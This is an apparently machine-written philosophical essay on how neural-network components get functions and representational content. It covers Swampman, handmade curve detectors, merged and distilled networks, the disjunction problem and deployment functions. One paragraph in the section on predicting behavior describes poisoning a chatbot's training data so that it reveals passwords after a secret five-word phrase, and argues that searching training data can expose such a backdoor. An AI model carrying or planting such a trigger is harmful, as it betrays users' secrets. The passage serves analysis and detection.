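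Cheng concludes in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* that the two sides are trying to explain different things. Neander's side wants to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait, while Sober's side wants to explain only why it has the trait rather than lacking it. Cheng considers both aims legitimate but thinks Sober's claim, even when properly understood, has exceptions, such as the transfer of genes between organisms that aren't parent and offspring.

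Neural networks normally fall under this exception. InceptionV1 existed before the first update to its weights and after the last, so its training resembles Maria's singing lessons rather than her audition. In the earlier batch of 100 pictures, ten wheels accounted for nearly all of a weight's gradient of −0.098. With a learning rate of 0.1, that weight rises by about 0.0098. If the batch had contained only the other 90 pictures, it would have fallen by 0.0002. This contrast is between the same network with two different values of a weight, which is the kind of contrast Sober thought natural selection could not explain.

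According to Shea, Dretske restricted his own theory to cases where learning had shaped the individual. Dretske thought that content could not explain behavior when it was natural selection among the individual's ancestors that had shaped it. Shea rejects this restriction. The disagreement makes little difference for components shaped by gradient descent, which meet the restriction because training changed the network whose behavior we want to explain.

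Sober's point still applies when developers choose among finished networks. Suppose a company trains twenty classifiers and releases the one that is best at recognizing wheels. The choice explains why the company's product is good at recognizing wheels, but not why that particular network is, since it already had the ability when the company picked it. "Selected for recognizing wheels" could refer to the training or to the choice, but only the training explains how the network acquired the ability.

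When researchers compare checkpoints to see how a model changed, they treat it as one network that persists through its updates. One could object that each update produces a new network, so that Sober's question would arise again in full, but this is an unnatural way to count networks.

### Predicting behavior from training history

Even someone who thinks training history explains nothing about a network's behavior can use it as evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we don't understand a network even though we know its weights exactly and can compute its output for any input. In particular, we often can't say how it will *generalize*, or handle inputs unlike those anyone has tried.

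Premise 1 is about everything that follows from the weights, which is much more than any person can work out. InceptionV1 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values from 0 to 255 per pixel, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. The weights determine an output for every one of them, but a researcher learns these outputs only by running the network or by understanding it well enough to predict them. If K is what the researcher has found out so far, P(y | x, K, H) can differ from P(y | x, K), even though P(y | x, θ, H) always equals P(y | x, θ).

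For example, the curve-task neuron's training pictures included no exceptions to the link between curves and gray, whereas the earlier neuron's included some, and its weights ended at 0.997 for curves and 0.003 for gray. If both neurons were part of networks so large that nobody could tell what the weights meant, a researcher who tested only objects like gray balls and red boxes would find no difference, because both neurons output 1 for a gray ball and −1 for a red box. But if she knew that only one training set contained exceptions, she could predict that the neurons would respond differently to a gray box. The neuron trained with exceptions outputs −0.994 for a gray box, and the curve-task neuron outputs 0.

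She could also have shown each of them a gray box. Once she has, the history adds nothing to what she knows about how they respond to it. In general, direct testing makes history redundant when the researcher already has the input, can run the network on it safely and easily, and wants to know only the output. History may also be redundant if she understands the mechanism well enough to predict the output without running the network. If a test contradicts what she expected from the history, she should believe the test.

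Training history is most useful when nobody knows which input to test. Suppose someone adds documents to a chatbot's training data that teach it to reveal passwords after a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases, so ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the right one. A researcher might find the phrase by searching the training data, and could then test it on the chatbot. Training history also helps when a situation is too dangerous or too rare to stage, such as an emergency in which a network is supposed to shut down a chemical plant.

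Training history can also support expectations about how a network will behave in new conditions. Shea argues that the outcomes natural selection or learning favors tend to be ones that a system can reach in many different circumstances. If training rewarded a network for recognizing wheels in all sorts of light, we have some reason to expect it to recognize them in a new kind of light. The inference is risky because the network may have relied on something that merely accompanied wheels in the training pictures, such as roads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi group knowledge of a model's training with its track record, since both can give us reason to trust the model's answers without explaining them. That seems a fair description of training history when it is used as evidence.

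None of this establishes how much training history adds to a good set of tests. An experiment could measure this by giving two groups of researchers the same model and test results, giving only one group the training records, and comparing how well each group predicts the model's behavior on inputs neither has seen.

### When the model is trained again

Premise 1 is about a model whose weights stay fixed. No equivalent premise holds for a model that developers train again, because its present weights leave out something that matters even to someone who could calculate everything that follows from them.

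Suppose we retrain both of the neurons with weights of 0.5 on their original tasks, starting from a curve weight of 0.3 and a gray weight of −0.1. The curve-task neuron's weights end at 0.7 and 0.3, as in the earlier example, so it outputs −0.4 for a gray square. The cues in the average task vary independently, which pulls each weight to 0.5 from any starting point, so the other neuron outputs 0 again. The two neurons were identical before retraining, so we could have predicted this difference only from their histories. If y′ is the output after retraining, then P(y′ | x, θ, H) is not equal to P(y′ | x, θ).

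History can matter even if developers continue training from the present weights. Many training programs use momentum, so each step depends partly on a running average of earlier gradients. Even when the latest gradient is zero, a weight keeps changing if its stored average is not zero, so two weights with the same value can change differently. The average carries information about past training, but it is part of the training program's present state and is stored separately from the weights.

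What history contributes therefore depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | What answers it | What history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the network give this output? | The input, the weights and the activations they produce | Nothing to a complete account of how it happened, though it may help researchers find one |
| Why does the network have this mechanism? | The training data, the loss and the course of training | The explanation itself |
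| What will the network do on new inputs? | Running it on them, or understanding the mechanism well enough to predict | Clues about which inputs to try and what to expect, but nothing more about an input once someone has tested it |
| What would the network do after retraining? | The starting weights, the data and the training method | For a repeat of the original training, most of the answer; for continued training, whatever the training program has stored besides the weights |

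## Networks that have the role without the history

Training can explain why a network has a mechanism only if training produced it. People sometimes write weights by hand, generate them with programs, average the weights of two models, or cut parts out of models that already work. The resulting components may do the same things as trained ones. Anyone who defines function by history has to decide whether these components have functions. Philosophers have argued about the same problem since 1987, using the example of a man made by lightning.

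### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp while, by chance, nearby matter forms a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues writing philosophy papers.

Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing selected his heart for pumping or any state of his brain for keeping track of trees. On a historical theory, his heart has no function. According to teleosemantics, his brain states also have no content, so he has no beliefs about the friends he greets. Hundertmark calls this by far the scariest threat to such theories. On a theory like Shea's, in which learning can create functions, Swampman would start with no functions but could begin to acquire them once he had learned something.

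The counterpart for networks would be a random initialization that happened to match InceptionV1's trained weights exactly. Neuron 3b:379 in this "swamp network" would respond to curves, and later layers would use its response. A historical theorist would have to deny that the neuron is *for* detecting curves. Real random networks are nothing like this, though they raise a separate problem for labels.

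Many defenders of teleosemantics reply that the Swampman case is too remote to matter. Papineau compares the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining another liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst doesn't refute the chemistry. Likewise, teleosemantics is a theory of representation in creatures that exist. He grants that real Swampmen would be evidence against it.

Some critics answer that evolution must have produced something similar. Suppose a mutation gave one animal, for the first time, an inner state that tracked snakes and made it flee. That state had no history of selection. The animal's offspring inherited the state because it had kept their parent alive, so in them it did have such a history. On a historical theory, only the offspring represented snakes, even though parent and offspring behaved alike. A defender can accept this, since any theory on which representation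 began at some point needs a first case, but can no longer dismiss the problem as fiction.

The reply is even weaker for neural networks. Some directions in the Pythia models already responded to particular inputs at step 0, before any training. If one of them also happened to lower the loss, it had a useful role before training had selected for it. People can also make components that have no training history, so a theory of actual networks has to cover them.

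A different reply tries to explain the intuition away. Dretske imagined a whirlwind that assembles an exact double of his car. The needle on the double's fuel gauge moves with the fuel in the tank, but Dretske expects us to agree that it doesn't have the function of indicating fuel, and so doesn't represent it. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* develops this reply with a theory that the cerebral cortex builds inner models of things it has encountered, much as a machine might take a mold of a hat and make a small plastic copy. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that resembles Elvis, the blob isn't a model of Elvis. Likewise, Swampman's brain states resemble models of Davidson's house and mother but aren't models of them, because neither the house nor the mother had any part in shaping those states.

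The paper allows Swampman a "pragmatic" kind of content. We can observe what he applies his inner structures to, and say that he opened the door because he expected to see his mother. But he can't have false thoughts. When Davidson takes an elm for a beech, his thought is false because the inner model he applies is, by its origin, a model of beeches. If Swampman's structure fits beeches and elms equally well, nothing determines which of them he is wrong about.

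Dretske's example of the car is less persuasive than he hoped. A driver who found the car would soon rely on its gauge, and most people would then call a stuck needle broken. The driver would have given the gauge a function. The account of Swampman's brain also depends on a particular theory of how the cortex learns, as the paper acknowledges. The point about error is more persuasive. In the swamp network, as in the neurons with two weights of 0.5, we can't tell from the weights alone whether an output is a mistake.

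### A curve detector built by hand

*Curve Circuits* provides a real case of a component with a familiar role and no training history. Before building it, the researchers had to work out an algorithm from InceptionV1's weights. A weight in the middle of a network is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons it connects respond to. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical study of the work, the researchers made grids of images showing the weights that lead into a neuron from earlier layers. Doing this neuron by neuron, they sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families.

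The algorithm they found works in stages. Filters that respond to simple edges feed neurons that respond to rough lines. These feed neurons for cleaner lines and small curves, which feed the curve detectors. In the last stage, which Olah and colleagues describe in more detail, the weights from an early curve neuron to a later one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position. The large positive weights trace the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. Other orientations use a rotated version of the same pattern, so understanding one of these circuits largely means understanding the others.

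The researchers then started from a blank network and set every weight themselves, using their description of the algorithm rather than the original values. Olah says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

The researchers compared the trained and handmade neurons by showing both sets the same drawn curves at a range of radii and orientations. The responses were close, but the handmade neurons were less robust to changes in color and texture.

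*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* concludes that the researchers' breakdown of the circuit accurately reflects how it is organized. The breakdown may be right about the main parts, but different mechanisms can respond alike to simple drawings. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights in the original whose role they don't understand, and some of these may let the trained neurons handle color and texture.

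InceptionV1 reportedly recovered most of its performance when handmade neurons replaced trained ones. This suggests that later layers could use the handmade neurons, which similar responses alone don't establish. But "most" is too vague for us to judge how good a substitute they are.

A handmade neuron labeled "curve detector" still responds to curves, though over a narrower range of images than the trained neuron. Whether a network uses that response depends on the network and has to be tested there. If the label also implies that gradient descent shaped the neuron to detect curves, that claim is false for the handmade one.

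The handmade neuron was designed rather than trained. On Millikan's theory, that design history can give it a function, but its makers had two purposes. They wanted neurons that detect curves, and they wanted neurons that behave like InceptionV1's, to test their understanding. Short lines crossing the curve affect the trained neurons. A handmade neuron that ignored those lines would still be a good curve detector, but it would be a less faithful replica.

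A design can also settle questions that a training record can't, such as whether the curve-task neuron is for detecting curves or gray. If an engineer gives a neuron the same weights and writes "detects curves" in the code, her intention is clear, though she may be wrong about what the neuron does.

A handmade circuit can show what a mechanism does, but learning why training produces that mechanism requires training networks. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. In the models they examined, some attention heads retrieve the labels of examples similar to the new sentence. A signal that Gao and Gao call a gate turns on this retrieval once some label has appeared twice. They built the circuit once by hand and once by training a small transformer from scratch. The trained network developed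 the same parts, but it developed the gate only when training penalized retrieval.

### Copied, compiled, merged, edited and distilled networks

*Copying* is the simplest case. Suppose a company copies InceptionV1 onto a thousand phones because it classifies images well, which it does partly because neuron 3b:379 detects curves. Each copy of the neuron then exists partly because the original detected curves, so it meets Millikan's definition and inherits the historical function. A vestige in the same file is copied too, but it doesn't gain a function, because it contributes nothing to the performance that led the company to copy the file. Even if a swamp network were identical to a copy bit for bit, only the copy would have historical functions.

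*Compiling* means having a program translate instructions into weights. Olah's Python script is a modest example. Since the network was never trained, its parts have no historical function from training, and the programmer's purpose takes its place. A compiler may also add components that the programmer didn't specify, such as a neuron that supplies a constant. To find out what these are for, one has to look at the compiler's design.

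*Merging* combines the weights of two or more trained networks, often by averaging them. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds only to curves, with a curve weight of 1 and a gray weight of 0. In the other network, the corresponding neuron has weights of 0 and 1 and responds only to gray. The merged neuron is

a = ½(1 + 0)·c + ½(0 + 1)·g = 0.5c + 0.5g

This is the same formula as for the curve-task and average-task neurons, but it arises in a third way. Training selected each parent for something, but no training step involved a neuron that responded to both cues, so nothing selected the merged neuron for responding to both. It has inherited parts of two functions but has no function of its own. However, when the two parents had the same function and similar weights, it is natural to say that the merged neuron inherits that function.

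*Editing* changes some components and leaves the rest alone. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing animal heads and necks from InceptionV1 made the network misclassify animals facing right. The other components kept their histories, but any neuron that had mattered only because it fed the missing detector became a vestige. An edit can also give a single neuron a mixed history. *Curve Detectors* suggests that editing the curve circuits could remove their response to short crossing lines, which is unwanted when someone uses the neurons to trace curves. Training would still explain why an edited neuron responds to curves, but the neuron would ignore the lines because the editor wanted it to.

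An AI system can also do the editing. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, gave an AI agent access to the weights of small language models and asked it to add abilities they lacked, without using gradient descent. To let one model multiply 20-digit numbers, the agent added 100 attention heads and 6,252 neurons to the first 12 of its 28 layers. It changed none of the original weights, so those layers now contain both designed and trained components.

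The agent's work somewhat resembles natural selection, because it tested each version of its additions and kept or reverted it. In one session on adding numbers, a version scored only 14 percent on 20-digit numbers and 0 percent on 24-digit ones, so the agent revised it. The agent chose the final version over actual alternatives, which doesn't happen with a neuron shaped by gradient descent. In 21 of 55 sessions, a small numerical search also set some of the constants, so different weights within one added module may have different kinds of history.

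*Distillation* trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student need not receive any of the teacher's weights. Its components have their own history of selection instead of the teacher's, and success may have been defined differently in that history. For example, the curve-task neuron outputs 0 for a gray square when the right answer is −1. If a student neuron learns to match its outputs on pictures in which shape and color vary independently, the student also ends up with weights of 0.5 and outputs 0 for a gray square. But 0 was the right answer in the student's training, so training selected the student partly for reproducing the teacher's mistake.

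### Functions without a past

Some philosophers who like the idea that content depends on function have tried to define function without history, partly so that Swampman can have functions and content. Hundertmark discusses the two most developed attempts, by Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay.

On Schroeder's theory, a thing has the function of doing φ if a regulating system regulates it toward doing φ. A regulating system carries information about whether it has reached a goal state, feeds information about its own state and outputs back into itself, and uses this feedback to get closer to the goal, as a body does when it controls its temperature. A toad's brain state represents prey if something regulates the state toward matching the presence of prey. Swampman's body regulates its temperature from the first minute, so it has functions from then on.

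The theory oddly implies that neuron 3b:379 would have a function during training and lose it on release. Gradient descent looks like a regulator, because it uses the loss to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. But once developers freeze the weights, nothing corrects the neuron when it misfires, unless we count the people who monitor and retrain the model as part of the regulating system.

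For Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which is roughly how successfully the organism and its relatives leave descendants. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, since pumping would help. The theory applies to individual traits, because Nanay doubts that historical theories can say which traits belong to the same type without circular reasoning. Nanay uses it to explain the states that guide actions, such as a representation of how far away a cup is and how heavy it will be.

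Networks don't have fitness, but we could use low loss instead. A neuron would have the function of doing φ if doing φ would lower the average loss over some set of inputs D. The same test would apply to trained, handmade and accidental neurons. As it stands, this definition is too broad. Almost any neuron would lower the loss if it signaled the correct answer, so almost every neuron would have that function. According to Hundertmark, Nanay lets functions depend partly on what we want to explain, which would help narrow them down. But relying on our interests is awkward in a theory meant to explain how minds, and hence their interests, are possible.

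### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark argues that neither theory really gets rid of history. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Both theories rely on *dispositions*, or what something would do in certain conditions. Schroeder needs systems that would change a representation if it didn't match the world. Nanay needs systems that would increase fitness if a representation carried the right information.
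2. Whether these systems would do so depends on the rest of the brain, the body and the surroundings.
3. We can count the actual body and surroundings, or we can ask what would happen under standard conditions.
4. If we count the actual ones, content comes and goes too easily. In complete darkness nothing would correct a visual state, so on Schroeder's theory a hallucination in the dark would have no content. On Nanay's, an animal whose situation prevents any behavior from adding to its fitness would have no action-guiding representations, though it plainly still acts.
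5. If we appeal to standard conditions, we have to say what they are. The most plausible answer is that everything is working as designed. Design is a matter of history, and in living things it usually comes from selection.

Appealing to standard conditions is reasonable in itself. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water without the wrapping. But the standard conditions for seeing or acting include healthy eyes, nerves and muscles, and suitable surroundings, which are much harder to list without relying on what the parts are for.

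The dilemma leaves open the possibility of a nonhistorical account of standard conditions, and Hundertmark asks anyone who favors one to supply it. Hundertmark thinks a better reply would tie functions to what components of a type do, instead of what each would do by itself. Applying this reply to networks would require saying what makes two neurons the same type. Grouping neurons because they detect curves would assume the function that the type was supposed to establish, even though curve detectors seem a promising type because *Curve Detectors* reports them in every vision model the researchers examined in detail.

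The same dilemma arises for a network when we ask which inputs belong in D. Suppose InceptionV1 sorts pictures from a wildlife camera. If D is whatever the camera is sending now, detecting curves lowers the loss by day but not at night, when the pictures are black, so 3b:379 loses its function every evening. If D is the network's normal inputs, we need a reason to call daytime pictures normal. The obvious reasons are that the network trained on such pictures or that somebody built the system for them, and both are historical.

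Engineers can often write down a *test distribution* instead, which specifies the kinds of input and how often each occurs. It stays the same after dark and makes no reference to training. One could even be written for the swamp network. But a part's function then depends on which distribution is chosen. If the neuron with weights of 0.5 has the task of detecting curves, and curves and gray agree in 95 percent of the test pictures, its loss is 0.025. Setting the gray weight to zero raises the loss to 0.125, so responding to gray has a function. If the cues agree in only half the pictures, setting the gray weight to zero lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.125, so responding to gray has no function.

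Stating a distribution therefore removes the need for a history of selection, but someone has to choose the distribution. If anyone may choose, the neuron has as many functions as there are distributions, much as Cummins's functions vary with the capacity we want to explain. If the builders' choice has special authority, the neuron's function depends on history again, although that history is short and well documented. Rivadeneira Quintero, for example, fixed the test sets and the rules for judging them before the agent's first official session.

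Even if we state the test distribution carefully, we need to state separately what the network is supposed to do. All ten addition modules got every problem right in a test of 3,000 random sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 30 digits. But their design has a known weakness with columns whose digits add up to 9, where whether to carry depends on the column to the right. A run of five to eight such columns, depending on the module, can cause an error. The sum 444,445 + 555,555 has a run of five. Two random 30-digit numbers contain a run of five or more only about once in 4,000 cases, and nearly three-quarters of tests like this one would include no sum with such a run. If a module's function is to add numbers of up to 30 digits, a wrong answer to such a sum is a failure, however rarely the test distribution produces one.

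## Choosing the standard by which a component counts as wrong

It is easy to tell when an addition module has made a mistake, because everyone agrees on the sum. With many other components, people can agree on everything the component does but disagree about whether it has gone wrong. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen discuss an example from philosophy in which someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. Wentworth applies the example to neural networks. Suppose a network that removes noise from pictures contains a vector that is active when a picture shows a horse. When someone gives the network a dark picture of a cow, the vector becomes active and the network fills in the details of a horse.

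A researcher who labels the vector "horse" has to say that it was wrong about the cow, and the network may need repair. If she labels it "horse or cow at night", the vector was right, and only the label "horse" needed correcting.

### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a label like "horse or cow at night" joins alternatives with "or". It affects any theory on which a state represents whatever causes it or correlates with it. On such a theory, the frog's state means "fly or pellet". Petersen also mentions neurons that respond to pictures of the actor Halle Berry. If one fires at a picture of an impersonator, the theory implies that it means "Halle Berry or a Halle Berry impersonator", so the firing is not an error.

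Measuring the correlation more carefully doesn't help. Suppose a researcher tests the horse vector on 10,000 pictures, including 1,000 of horses and 50 of cows at night, and it is active for exactly those 1,050. Its activity has a correlation of 0.97 with the label "horse" and of 1 with "horse or cow at night". If further tests show that the vector also responds to some camels, she can add those to the label and restore the perfect score. The same is true of mutual information. If V is the vector's activity and B is the property named in the label, then

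I(V, B) ≤ H(V)

and the two sides are equal when B fully determines V. A label that lists everything that activates the vector therefore always scores at least as well as any other, and the vector can never be wrong about it. One could prefer "horse" because it is shorter. That is a sensible way to choose between descriptions, but it makes the cow an exception to a rough description, not a mistake by the network.

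Wentworth worries that researchers who rely on correlation will misunderstand vectors that are sometimes wrong. If they look for a vector that is active if and only if there is a horse, they may miss the one the network uses for horses. Or they may find it and call it polysemantic, when it has a single meaning and is occasionally wrong.

The researcher also needs to check that the error belongs to the network. One commenter on the dialogue describes a sparse autoencoder direction labeled "cat" that is also active for raccoons. The network's own cat detector may confuse the two animals, or the autoencoder may have found a slightly wrong direction. Even if the detector confuses them, later layers may correct the error. Another commenter doubts that networks need components with tidy meanings. A network could recognize objects perfectly with components such as "horse or night cow or submarine",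 provided it had enough of them in the right combinations. Calling any one of those components wrong for responding to a cow would be a mistake.

### Past training, future correction and bad predictions

Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimized the vector for. If training shaped it to be active exactly when horses are present, then it represents horses, even though the optimization was imperfect and cows sometimes activate it. This applies the historical account of function to a vector, and it requires researchers to study the selection pressures in training as well as the finished network. Wentworth presents it as one way to solve the problem, "not necessarily" the right one. Its advantage over correlation is that it allows some of the vector's activations to count as errors.

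By the historical standard, whether the vector is wrong about the cow depends on the training data. The network learned to remove noise by comparing its output with clean pictures. If some of those pictures showed cows at night, responding to a cow added horse details and raised the loss. Training worked against this response without eliminating it, so the response is an error. If none of the pictures showed cows at night, the vector helped only with horses, which all had a horse-like outline, and training can't separate cues that always occur together. The vector is then wrong about the cow if it is for detecting horses, but right if it is for detecting the outline. The clean pictures might also have been faulty. If an earlier program had turned dark cows into horses, responding to cows lowered the loss, so the vector is right.

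A commenter raises the second of these possibilities about people. If none of your ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against mistaking one for a horse. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. If you tell a friend that you saw a horse, and the friend points out the horns, your brain may stop responding to cows as if they were horses. By this standard, the response was a malfunction because it was about to be corrected. This standard is hard to apply to networks. Whether a component is wrong today would depend on whether the company retrains the model next month, and no component could be wrong in a model that nobody trains again.

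Another commenter proposes a standard that doesn't depend on selection. The vector is wrong about the cow if its activity leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the network predicts brown fur and black-and-white spots with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" describes the vector well. But if the network confidently predicts a horse and the light shows a cow, the vector was wrong. The commenter's main objection to the historical standard is that we can be right or wrong about things that never mattered to our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

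This proposal is attractive because researchers can test it on the finished model, by gradually brightening the picture and checking whether the network still draws a horse. It also treats handmade and trained components alike. But it only works when the network predicts something we can check and we know what that is. A classifier that outputs only the word "horse" makes no prediction about fur. For a language model, whether a component counts as wrong depends on what we take the prediction to be, because the model can correctly predict the next sentence of a text even when that sentence is false.

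### The historical standard for language models

Petersen raises this difficulty in the dialogue. When a language model outputs "the earth is flat", we say it made a mistake, but it may have predicted the next words well. Perhaps the output is wrong only in the sense that a false sentence in Wikipedia is wrong, because people read it as a statement about the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some states inside language models are about the world regardless of how anyone interprets the output. To qualify, a state must carry information about something in the world and must have been selected for carrying that information. Models trained only on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text were in contact with the world. Similarly, people who have never been near enriched uranium can think about it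 because they heard of it from others.

As in other teleosemantic theories, the history of selection makes error possible. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of neurons in the visual cortex that natural selection favored because they detect edges. These neurons can also fire when someone looks at the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which a triangle seems to have sides where nothing is drawn. When they do, they misrepresent the picture, because their function is to detect edges.

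Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning to show that language models have a suitable history. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the chatbot toward answers the second model scores highly. A related method, direct preference optimization, uses the comparisons without a separate scoring model. If the people comparing answers prefer accurate ones, then success depends on facts about the world as well as on which words usually follow which. A component that helps the chatbot name the right capital city survives this training because it carries information about capitals, and so acquires the function of carrying that information.

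A chatbot that often invents facts can still have components that training selected for tracking facts, which is why we can call its inventions errors rather than just unusual text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that predicting text may be enough in some cases. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorizing sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed directions that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. On the historical account, these directions have the function of tracking the board. If one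 of them marks an opponent's square as "mine", it is wrong, even if the next move the network predicts is legal. But Othello has explicit rules that determine which moves are legal and who has won, and most text follows no such rules. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward argument and the argument from text prediction more tentative.

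The argument from fine-tuning faces a difficulty because people reward answers they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them share a misconception, training favors components that track the misconception, and by the historical standard those components work as they should. Coelho Mollo raised a similar worry in a talk at a conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026), saying that anyone who applies theories of biological representation to networks has to show that training selects for tracking the world and not merely people's representations of it. Coelho Mollo added that it is unclear whether training is the right kind of learning to create such functions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that Coelho Mollo and Millière have identified the right kind of connection to the world but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

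How serious the worry is probably depends on how developers scored the answers. If they ran the computer programs the chatbot wrote, its score depended on whether the programs worked, not on anyone's opinion of them. If they asked people which of two essays on nutrition seemed more accurate, training may have rewarded popular beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry much about whether content is fully determinate, since theories of representation are meant to be scientific explanations. But someone checking a chatbot can't set the matter aside so easily, because she may need to distinguish "true" from "widely believed".

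### Deployment functions

People usually build AI systems for a purpose, and a different standard of error starts from that purpose. Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the same conference, defends this approach. ("Metasemantics" is the study of what gives words and mental states their meanings.) Williams calls the resulting functions *deployment functions* and defines them at two levels:

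- A system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's doing G by doing F.

If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. If one of the chatbot's components helps it answer by carrying information about capital cities, carrying that information is the component's function.

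According to Williams, Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of a trained neural network can't get functions from people's intentions. Unlike a watchmaker, who knows what each gear is supposed to do, the engineers who train the network don't know how its components work, so they lack the beliefs they would need to have intentions about them.

Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Williams concludes that the minerals' function was to form plates, because that is how they contributed to the Romans' purpose.

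Hurshman could answer that forming plates was merely a useful effect, and that calling it a function adds nothing to Cummins's definition. But ordinary usage seems to support Williams. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and it is natural to say the yeast was there to make the bread rise. The bakers did choose to add something that made bread rise, though, whereas nobody chooses to add a particular neuron. Hurshman's argument therefore still counts against saying that engineers *intended* a neuron to detect curves, but it doesn't rule out the indirect functions that Williams describes.

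Williams thinks a theory of function for AI should provide a standard that components can fail to meet, allow for misrepresentation, and fit what researchers use the theory to explain. In Williams's view, historical functions and deployment functions both meet the first two requirements, but only deployment functions meet the third. Interpretability researchers want to predict failures, reduce harmful behavior and build models that serve people better. Williams calls these concerns "largely ahistorical". They are about how well a model performs the tasks we use it for now, which may differ from the tasks it learned in training.

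Williams's definition may not provide the standard for components that it seems to. On this definition, a component has a function if it *contributes* to what people use the system for. A component that has stopped contributing would then have no function to fail at, like the diseased heart on Cummins's definition. Williams says that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", which helps only if we know what makes a contribution characteristic. It might be the contribution the component made last week, or the one it makes on most inputs. The first option relies on history, though the history of the component's use rather than its training. The second requires someone to decide which inputs count, which was also a difficulty for theories that tried to define biological functions without history.

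For a deployed model, however, someone can often solve this problem by choosing the standard. A company could test the model on a fixed set of questions, record that a component tracked capital cities, and treat later departures from that as malfunctions. It would rely on a short history it had documented itself and would not have to reconstruct anything about training.

### When people disagree about the use, or change it

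Suppose a farmer uses a camera and a neural network to count horses, and the road authority uses the same network to warn drivers about large animals. If the horse vector becomes active for a cow at night, the farmer's count is wrong but the warning to drivers is correct. Williams's definition includes what people design, deploy *or* use a system to do, so the vector has two deployment functions and is both right and wrong about the cow. Naming the use, as in "wrong for counting horses", removes the apparent contradiction. "This component misrepresents" is therefore incomplete until we specify the use, much as "3b:379 is a curve detector" leaves out the capacity to which the neuron contributes.

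Sometimes people want incompatible things from one answer. A company may deploy a chatbot to give balanced information about medicines, while a user wants it to confirm a belief about vaccines. Williams's definition does not rank these purposes. We could put the company's purpose first because the company is responsible for the product, but that would be a decision about responsibility, which no study of the network could support or refute.

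The use can also change overnight. If a company stops using a model to write fiction and starts using it to answer medical questions, a component that makes up convincing details goes from helpful to harmful without any change in the weights. Under this standard, a function is not a fixed property of the component, just as a rock can become a paperweight without changing. This helps someone monitoring the chatbot, because invented details are a problem after the switch whatever training rewarded. But labels can go out of date while the model stays the same, so each label should include the use it was written for.

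In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga takes a position between the two standards, arguing that an artifact's function depends on both people's intentions and how the artifact is reproduced. This view might suit a model that a company keeps copying to new servers because it answers questions well, and might give less weight to a use somebody invented yesterday.

Deployment functions can establish that the horse vector is failing at its job of counting horses, but they can't explain how the failure came about. To find out why the vector responds to cows at night, the farmer's engineers would have to look at the training pictures, as with the classifier that mistook sheepdogs in snow for wolves. Williams's claim that researchers' concerns are largely ahistorical is therefore plausible about what counts as a failure, but less plausible about how to prevent future failures.

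### A component that predicts false statements

The standards diverge most clearly when a model learned from text that contains falsehoods and people then use it to tell the truth. Suppose a language model contains a component whose activation m is 1 when the text is leading up to a common misconception and 0 otherwise. After the words "Humans use only", for example, m is 1, because many people have written "ten percent of their brains". To keep things simple, suppose that text like this can continue in just two ways, one false and one true, and that people write the false one 80 percent of the time. The model gives the false continuation a probability p, where

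ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · m

and w is the weight that later layers give the component. Training on text sets w to about 1.39, which makes p equal to 0.8. Ablating the component sets m to zero and makes p equal to 0.5.

A company uses the model as a chatbot to answer questions truthfully. It later fine-tunes the chatbot on accurate answers, which changes w to −2.94 but does not change the component itself. The table shows the model's average loss on ordinary text that leads up to a misconception, and how often the chatbot gives false answers to questions about misconceptions.

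| Model | Loss on ordinary text | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.50 | 80% |
| Before fine-tuning, component ablated | 0.69 | 50% |
| After fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5% |
| After fine-tuning, component ablated | 0.69 | 50% |

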